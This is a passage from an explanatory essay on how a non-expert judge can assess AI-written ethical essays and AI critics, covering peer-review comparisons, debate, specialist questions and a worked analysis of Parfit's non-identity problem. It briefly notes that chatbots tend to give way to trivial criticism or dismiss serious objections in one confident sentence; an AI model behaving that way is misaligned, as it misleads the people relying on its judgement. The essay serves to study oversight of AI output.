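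All these questions had known answers, because fact-checkers had compared the COVID claims with journal articles and experts had verified the law and Lojban answers. The researchers could therefore tell whether a debate had moved people towards the truth or merely towards the better debater. Nobody can check this when the debate is about whether it is wrong to buy chicken, so the AIs should debate whether the essay leaves a standard objection unanswered. Specialists can supply an answer key for that question, and the defender can win by pointing to a passage that the judge can read.

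### Better-rated reports

An AI critic's report on an essay is like a referee's report for a journal. In October 2026, King and Worthington claimed in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI now writes better reports than well-paid human experts. They work at Harvard, where the rapidPeer service pays scholars to review colleagues' drafts before they are submitted to journals. They collected 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers under two conditions. In one, it had only the paper and the human reviewers' instructions. In the other, it had a purpose-written prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

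GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews. Times Higher Education reports that three former editors of leading journals also ranked ten randomly selected pairs. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 100% of pairs, and the editors preferred it 87% of the time. The 87% probably counts individual rankings, since 26 out of 30 is 87% if each editor ranked all ten pairs. Those rankings would still cover only ten pairs.

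The AI reviews also received higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed, including "sources". According to King and Worthington, they contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. But a high rating for sources doesn't show that a review caught more missing literature. A review might impress readers by listing six works as missing, even if the paper already cites two of them and no specialist would expect the other four. To measure how much missing literature the reviews caught, before anyone saw them, specialists would have to list the works each paper should have discussed. Researchers would then count how many of those works each review named.

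The political scientist Paul Musgrave objects that the people and AI judging the reviews did not have the original papers, and so could judge only a review's form and not its scholarship. This matters for missing literature, because a reader without the paper can't see which works it already cites. He also complains that nobody tested whether form or substance decided the result. This seems too harsh, since King and Worthington say they rewrote human reviews in the AI's style and checked the reviews' claims against the papers. But neither step measures how many important omissions in a paper the reviews failed to catch.

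Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays another doubt about whether the editors were experts in the papers' subjects. If they weren't, they were in much the same position as the judge, and their rankings show which reports impress a well-informed outsider. Other comparisons of human and AI reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, covering 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

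### Too many objections

Musgrave also points out that the best human reviewers find and explain the few points that matter rather than listing every small fault. A critic asked for objections can always produce some, however good the argument is, so the judge has to tell the standard ones from the trivial ones.

AI critics make this harder by writing so much. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), reviews by a GPT model raised a median of 36 separate concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews. At the machine-learning conference ICLR, the GPT reviews covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, while a human reviewer covered 27% of those raised by the others. After the researchers adjusted for length, GPT was about level with the humans, so its better coverage came largely from making more points.

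Even a fairly good judge can end up with a shortlist of mostly trivial objections. Suppose, as an illustration, that a critic makes 36 objections to the chicken essay, of which three are standard and the rest are trivial. If the judge keeps 80% of the standard objections and 20% of the trivial ones, the shortlist will contain on average 2.4 standard objections and 6.6 trivial ones, so only about 27% of it will be standard.

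A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues suggests that people can miss useful leads even in a short list. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, and half also received about six questions written by GPT-4 to help them check it. Where GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought at least one of these questions would probably lead a non-expert in the right direction, though often fewer than half would. The people who received them did no better, answering 73% correctly compared with 74% for the others. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

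One possible remedy is to require a published source for every objection, though a source shows only that somebody has made the objection, not that specialists expect an answer to it. Suppose the critic also complains that the essay never defines "factory farm", that chicken farmers would lose their jobs, and that plants may feel pain too. The complaint about the definition probably has no source, so the judge can set it aside. But people have published arguments about farmers' jobs and about whether plants can feel, so the requirement wouldn't rule out those two complaints.

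A stricter requirement that works better is a work in which someone sympathetic to the essay's position answers the objection at length. The inefficacy objection easily meets this requirement, because the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who thinks consequentialists can answer it, devoted much of a 2011 article to doing so. If this requirement removed 90% of the 33 trivial objections and none of the standard ones, the judge's shortlist would be 78% standard instead of 27%. However, it would also exclude a strong objection too recent for anyone to have answered. The judge should list such objections separately, as possible faults in the argument but not yet as omissions.

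The other remedy is to let the author's side reply. The judge sends the objections to the AI that wrote the essay and looks at what it has to change. It can deal with the farmers' jobs by adding a sentence about helping them find other work, and every premise stays as it was. To answer the inefficacy objection, it has to give up the claim that each purchase causes a bird to suffer. It might argue instead, as Kagan does, that each purchase has a small chance of affecting many birds. If a shop orders chickens in crates of 25 and orders one crate fewer whenever sales fall by 25, a shopper who stops buying one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of cancelling a crate. The expected effect is

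1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

Even without knowing the literature, the judge can see from the change of premise that the objection was serious. But the reply sounds conclusive, and a judge who stopped here might consider the matter settled, so the critic should have another turn. Mark Budolfson argued in 2019 that real supply chains have a lot of slack, because shops throw away unsold meat and suppliers ignore small changes in demand. If the chance of cancelling a crate is 1 in 1,000, the expected effect is 0.025 chickens. Defenders have replied with economic evidence about how farms respond to demand.

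The changes the author's AI has to make are stronger evidence than its concessions. Chatbots often give way to criticism, so the AI may rewrite a sound paragraph to satisfy a trivial objection. It may also dismiss a standard objection in one confident sentence. The judge should compare the old and new premises and ignore the AI's opinion of how serious the objection was. If the exchange ends with Budolfson's criticism unanswered, the judge can report that the essay now answers the inefficacy objection but not this criticism of its reply.

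### One question for a specialist

A specialist can often sort such a list in minutes because they know what people in the field currently argue about. The Times Higher Education opinion piece *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* describes a peer as someone who recognises a paper as part of "a field's live disputes". Some of this knowledge takes years to reach print. A specialist may know that an objection is still common in textbooks although hardly anyone now presses it, or that a recent paper has convinced many people that an old reply fails.

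Specialists have little time, and asking one whether an essay is any good amounts to asking for a full review. For the chicken essay, the judge could ask a much smaller question: "An essay argues that we shouldn't buy factory-farmed chicken because each purchase causes a bird to suffer. It answers the objections that chickens can't suffer and that animals have no rights. Which objection, if any, would you be surprised to find missing?" The specialist can answer without reading the essay or deciding whether its conclusion is true, and the judge can then check the essay for any objection the specialist names.

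If the judge already has a candidate objection, they can ask an even narrower question, such as whether specialists would expect a defence based on expected effects to answer Budolfson. But it is better to ask the open question before showing the specialist the AI critic's list. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* warns that reviewers who see the same AI assessment may share its blind spots, and suggests giving it to only one of them. The judge should also ask the specialist to answer without using an AI. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), an AI detector classified about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated.

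One specialist may have a narrow view of the field, so the judge should ask at least two, from opposing sides. Asking somebody who agrees with the essay's conclusion is particularly useful, since that person has no reason to make the essay look incomplete. If the two name different objections, the judge can check the essay for both, since the specialists don't necessarily disagree.

Specialists may also disagree about whether an objection is standard. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their effects, will probably expect any essay on buying chicken to discuss the inefficacy objection. Someone who thinks buying the meat is wrong because it makes the shopper complicit in cruelty may consider that objection beside the point. The judge can settle this case by looking at the essay's main premise. That premise is about what each purchase causes, so the essay needs to answer the inefficacy objection,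 whatever the second specialist thinks of arguments from effects.

In other cases, reading the essay won't settle whether it needs to answer an objection. One specialist may say that everyone has stopped worrying about the objection, while another still teaches it as the main difficulty. The judge can ask the first specialist which text answered it, and ask the second what is wrong with that text. If they still disagree, the judge should report that specialists are divided over whether the essay needs to answer the objection, and name the works each relies on.

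## One ethical argument judged step by step

As an illustration, suppose that an AI writes an essay defending a policy of using up a country's natural resources quickly. The essay admits that people will be much poorer in three centuries as a result. It then gives the following argument, which it presents as a discovery:

1. An act is wrong only if it leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
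2. A policy of using up resources changes who will be born.
3. The people born under the policy will have lives worth living, and without it they would never have existed.
4. So the policy wrongs nobody.

The judge finds the conclusion hard to believe but can't immediately say what is wrong with the argument. Philosophers call it the non-identity problem, but the judge has never heard of it.

### Reading the essay

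The judge can confirm premise 2 by thinking it through, though it sounds odd. Everyone grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a month later, their child would have been somebody else. A resource policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and these differences spread with each generation. After two or three centuries, probably nobody alive would also have existed under the other policy.

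The judge finds two gaps in the reasoning. Premise 1 is about which acts are wrong, but the conclusion is about whether the policy wrongs anybody, and the AI doesn't explain how the two are connected. The AI also leaves out people who are already alive when the policy starts. If fuel runs short in their old age, the policy leaves them worse off. The AI could close both gaps by concluding only that the policy isn't wrong, and by assuming that shortages begin long after these people have died.

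The judge then looks for counterexamples to premise 1. Suppose someone spitefully locks a colleague in a cupboard, and the colleague misses a flight that crashes. The act leaves the colleague better off, but it was still wrong. The AI can reply by limiting the premise to predictable effects. That wouldn't weaken its argument, because the policy's effect on who is born is predictable.

A second counterexample is harder to avoid. A mining company pays couples to conceive children who will have to work in its mines all their lives. The children's lives are hard but worth living, and these children would never have existed without the payments. If nobody else suffers, premise 1 implies that the company does nothing wrong.

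The judge now knows that the argument depends on premise 1 and that the essay doesn't defend that premise. But the judge still doesn't know whether philosophers have discussed a case like the mining company's, or whether the argument is new.

### Three plain-language searches

A judge without the philosophers' vocabulary has to search in everyday words. Three such queries, typed into a web search, gave very different results.

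| Query | Results | Results showing the problem's name |
|---|---|---|
| can a policy be wrong if the people it harms would not otherwise have been born | 19 | 8 |
| is an act wrong only if it makes someone worse off | 18 | 1 |
| using up natural resources is it unfair to future generations | 19 | 0 |

The query about people who would not otherwise have been born found the debate with its first result, Elizabeth Harman's *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004), which examines the claim that an act harms a person only if it makes that person worse off. An essay by Derek Parfit came fourth, and the name "non-identity problem" first appeared in the fifth result. The fourteenth result, McMahan's *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, explains the name in plain words as the challenge of saying why an act can be wrong when it isn't worse for the person it affects.

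The query about being worse off returned many pages about what harm is, and the name appeared only once, in a table of contents. These pages can still help the judge find another objection to premise 1. *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* discusses a problem with the usual test for harm, which compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If I poison a man whom somebody else was about to shoot, he may be no worse off than he would have been, though I have plainly harmed him. But this objection wouldn't tell the judge that the essay's main argument is decades old.

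The query about natural resources mostly returned pages about fairness between generations. The closest was *Intergenerational Justice*, which discusses whether future people can be victims of present choices, but it ranked eighteenth. A judge who tried only this query and read the first ten results might well conclude that nobody had made the AI's argument before.

The query that worked described the puzzling step in the argument, while the others described the argument's topic or a single premise. Three queries on one search engine are too few to establish a rule, but a judge loses little by searching for the most surprising step first.

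### Parfit's version

Once the judge has the name, the literature is easy to find. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the main cases, six families of response and the objections to each, with a long bibliography. *Harming Future Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, traces the first mentions to Thomas Schwartz in 1978 and Robert Adams in 1979, with longer discussions by Gregory Kavka in 1982 and, most famously, Parfit in 1984. According to the abstract of Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, Adams, Parfit and Schwartz discovered the argument independently. An AI might also have worked it out independently, but the argument would still not be historically new.

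The closest forerunner of the AI's argument is Parfit's 1983 essay *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, which came fourth in the successful search. Its subtitle calls the problem "The Identity Problem", and Parfit used the name "non-identity problem" in his book the following year. A judge who searched only for the later name might therefore miss the essay.

In a case Parfit calls Depletion, a community uses up certain resources instead of conserving them. Life is slightly better for two centuries but may later be much worse, though still well worth living. The people living in that later period would never have existed if the community had conserved the resources. Parfit uses the British miners' strike of 1974 to show how easily events change who is born. The strike closed television down an hour early, which changed the timing of thousands of conceptions.

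Parfit anticipates the judge's cupboard example. A drunk driver causes a crash in which you lose a leg, and a year later the injury saves you from conscription and death. The driver is still to blame, because he couldn't have known the injury would save you. The principle Parfit considers, "Wrongs Require Victims", therefore covers only choices that we *know* will be worse for no one.

But he rejects the principle. Let *W* be the AI's premise 1, *F* the facts in premises 2 and 3, and *N* the conclusion that the policy isn't wrong. Everyone can agree that

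(*W* and *F*) → *N*.

The AI accepts *W* and *F*, and infers *N*. Someone who accepts *F* but is sure that *N* is false can use the same conditional to infer that *W* is false. Parfit reasons in much this way, because he is sure there is at least some moral objection to a choice that predictably causes a catastrophe, even if the choice is worse for no one. Who is right depends on whether premise 1 is more plausible than the judgement that such a policy is wrong, and logic alone doesn't settle that.

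Parfit tests the principle with two medical programmes, of which a government can afford only one. One would treat pregnant women for a condition that handicaps the child they are carrying. The other would advise women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, so that they have a different, healthy child. Each would lead to 1,000 healthy births a year instead of 1,000 births with the same handicap. Cancelling the treatment programme would be worse for particular children, but cancelling the advice programme wouldn't be worse for anyone. Parfit is inclined to judge the programmes equally worthwhile, which suggests that it makes no moral difference whether a choice is worse for particular people.

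### Where the replies attack

Premise 1 looks like a single claim, but David Boonin's version of the problem shows that it contains three. Gardner, in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*, a review of Boonin's 2014 book of that name, sets out his version. The doctor of a woman called Wilma tells her that if she conceives now, her child will have a disability but a life worth living. If she first takes a daily pill for two months, she will have a healthy child instead. She conceives now and has Pebbles, who is blind. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, Rocks, who could see. To show that Wilma did nothing wrong, the argument needs every link in this chain:

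the act is wrong → it wrongs someone → it harms someone → it leaves someone worse off.

The argument's first step assumes that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody, which is the gap the judge noticed. The usual response to the problem, especially among consequentialists, is to deny this assumption and hold that a choice can be wrong because it makes the world worse, even if it wrongs nobody. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, proposes that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Suppose depletion leads to a billion people with a welfare of 40 each, and conservation to a different billion with 70 each. Depletion then has the worse outcome, though nobody in it can complain of being worse off.

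The principle doesn't cover cases in which the number of people differs. Suppose depletion would lead to two billion people at a welfare level of 40. If we judge outcomes by total welfare, this is better than a billion people at 70, because the total is 80 billion instead of 70 billion. For the same reason, 100 billion people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living, would be better still. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Judging by average welfare avoids it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would then be wrong to add a very happy child if everyone else is even happier. Giving up premise 1 creates new difficulties, so the AI could make a reasonable case for keeping it, but it doesn't do so in its essay.

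Other philosophers deny the second link, holding that an act can wrong people by violating their rights even if it doesn't harm them. In Kavka's slave child case, which closely resembles the judge's mining company, a couple take $50,000 to conceive a child who will become a rich man's slave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an airline agent who refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but it still wrongs him. Critics reply that if violating a right explains what is wrong with the slave contract, then an enslaved couple who can't escape would also wrong any child they had, which is hard to believe.

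The third link depends on what counts as harm. On a non-comparative view, causing someone pain or disease harms them even if they would otherwise not have existed. The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin gives the example of someone dropping you a gold bar from the sky as a gift and injuring you with it. They have harmed you even though the gold more than makes up for the injury. Critics doubt that this sense of harm is clear enough, or matters enough, to show that the act is wrong.

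Other critics accept the whole chain but reply that somebody is still worse off. One such reply relies on a description. Whoever "the country's future people" turn out to be, they will be poorer under depletion. Parfit considers a similar reply about a 14-year-old girl who has a child now instead of waiting. He compares it to praising a general because his side always wins, when the general changes sides whenever he is about to lose. The description refers to different people in the two outcomes, so nobody in particular is worse off.

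Melinda Roberts appeals to probability instead. Before the couple sign the slave contract, their chance of conceiving this particular child is tiny whether they sign or not. Suppose it is one in a million, and the child's welfare would be 20 as a slave and 80 if free. His expected welfare is then 0.00002 if they sign and 0.00008 if they don't, so signing is worse for him. The same reasoning might apply to depletion. It doesn't help with Wilma's case, because Pebbles could never have existed without the disability.

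Other replies locate the wrong in the agent's attitudes, such as a failure to care about the people who will suffer. This standard could condemn a government that ignored future generations, but it may be too lenient on one that considered them carefully and depleted the resources anyway.

### Boonin's defence of the conclusion

Boonin argues that every attempt to reject one of the premises fails, and that we should accept what he calls the Implausible Conclusion, that Wilma does nothing wrong. He thinks we find this hard to believe because a choice that results in people having a low quality of life usually makes them worse off, and we carry this expectation over to the unusual cases where it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers who have the distinction clearly in mind still think depletion is wrong.

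Gardner calls Boonin's argument highly compelling but objects to how he formulates it. Boonin concludes only that Wilma's choice isn't wrong, but an act can be permissible even when there is a moral reason against it, as when you break a lunch date to save a drowning child. Gardner points out that similar reasoning would show that Wilma had no moral reason at all to wait, which is even harder to accept.

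*Why Wear Blinders?* (2019) criticises Boonin's approach as too narrow. Boonin's *Solving the Non-Identity Problem* (2019) answers six critics and defends accepting the conclusion as the more satisfactory response. *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* examines further implications of his solution that seem even less plausible.

### The verdict on the essay

The judge can now compare the AI's essay with Parfit's argument, premise by premise. Both use a choice to deplete resources, the effect of that choice on who will exist, lives worth living, and the principle that a wrong needs a victim. The judge can quote both texts to show that the AI's essay repeats a known argument.

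It also omits the standard response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that theorists commonly treat the non-identity cases as a counterexample to the idea behind premise 1. The AI presents one of the best-known counterexamples to its own premise as support for it, and never explains why readers should keep the premise. The judge can report this without agreeing with Parfit.

Calling the argument refuted would be too strong. In 1983 Parfit conceded that he did not yet have an adequate reply to people who reject his alternative principle, and a year later he wrote that some writers accept the conclusion about Depletion. He remained confident himself, and Parfit (2017) calls principles like premise 1 "deeply mistaken", partly because they imply that we would do nothing wrong if we all chose to have no children and so ended human history. But Boonin defended the conclusion at book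 length in 2014, and specialists were still answering him years later.

The AI could repair the omission by revising its essay to discuss the standard response, but that would add nothing new. Nor would changing the resource from oil to groundwater. To make a contribution, the AI would have to give specialists something new to answer. For example, it might answer Gardner by accepting that there is a moral reason to conserve, even though depletion is not wrong. It would then have to explain where that reason comes from if depletion leaves nobody worse off.

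If Boonin and his critics haven't offered that explanation, it might be new. The judge would name Boonin as the closest predecessor, describe the difference, search again for the explanation itself, and then ask a specialist whether anyone has already answered Gardner this way.

### Testing a search on known answers

The judge found the debate because one query happened to describe the right step. Before relying on a search that finds nothing, the judge could use a known-answer test to estimate how often this method works.

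The tester starts with encyclopedia entries in which specialists set out an argument and the standard objections to it, and uses those objections as the answer key. The tester then rewrites each argument in plain words, leaving out names such as "Parfit" and "non-identity problem" and replacing famous cases such as Depletion with new ones. The judge or tool looks for objections to the rewritten argument, and someone who knows the subject checks them against the key. An objection counts as a match if it makes the same point, even in different words.

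People who don't know the answers should write the search queries. Anyone who has heard of the non-identity problem knows that the argument depends on who will be born, and can easily mention that in a query. The three queries above have this weakness, so they may make the debate look easier to find than it is. The tester should also block the encyclopedia entry that supplied the answer key. Otherwise a tool can score well by finding that one page, and it won't have such a page for an argument that no encyclopedia covers.

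Suppose the tester takes one objection from each of 40 entries, and the tool finds 28. Its estimated recall is 28/40, or 70%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40) ≈ 0.14,

so the true figure for objections like these could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 84%. That is a wide range. If 60% of essays face a known objection, an empty search would leave a risk of 40% at the low end and 19% at the high end. A test with 160 entries would cut the margin to about 7 percentage points.

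Taking four objections from each of ten entries would save work but could make the result less precise. A tool that finds the name "non-identity problem" will probably find all four objections in that entry, and a tool that doesn't may miss them all. If the tool always found all four or none, the tester would learn no more from the 40 objections than from ten, and the margin of error would grow to about 28 points.

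A larger test won't correct a bias in the choice of objections. Encyclopedias tend to include the best-known objections, which many books and articles repeat. This makes them easier to find in a search, and a language model is more likely to remember them from its training. Suppose that 28 of the 40 objections in the test are famous and 12 are obscure, and that the tool finds 25 of the famous ones (89%) but only 3 of the obscure ones (25%). Its overall score is still 70%. If 80% of the objections to the essays that the judge will actually receive are obscure, the expected recall is

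0.2 × 89% + 0.8 × 25% ≈ 38%.

The tester should therefore report the two groups separately and include more than twelve obscure objections, because twelve are too few for a precise estimate. The additional ones could come from specialist journals or from articles published after the model's training ended. Even a low score on obscure objections may overstate the model's ability, because a test can include only objections that somebody already knows how to find.

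The tester should also record which objections each tool missed. If the tester runs two tools on the same test, these records show how many of the first tool's misses the second one catches, and so whether it is worth using both.
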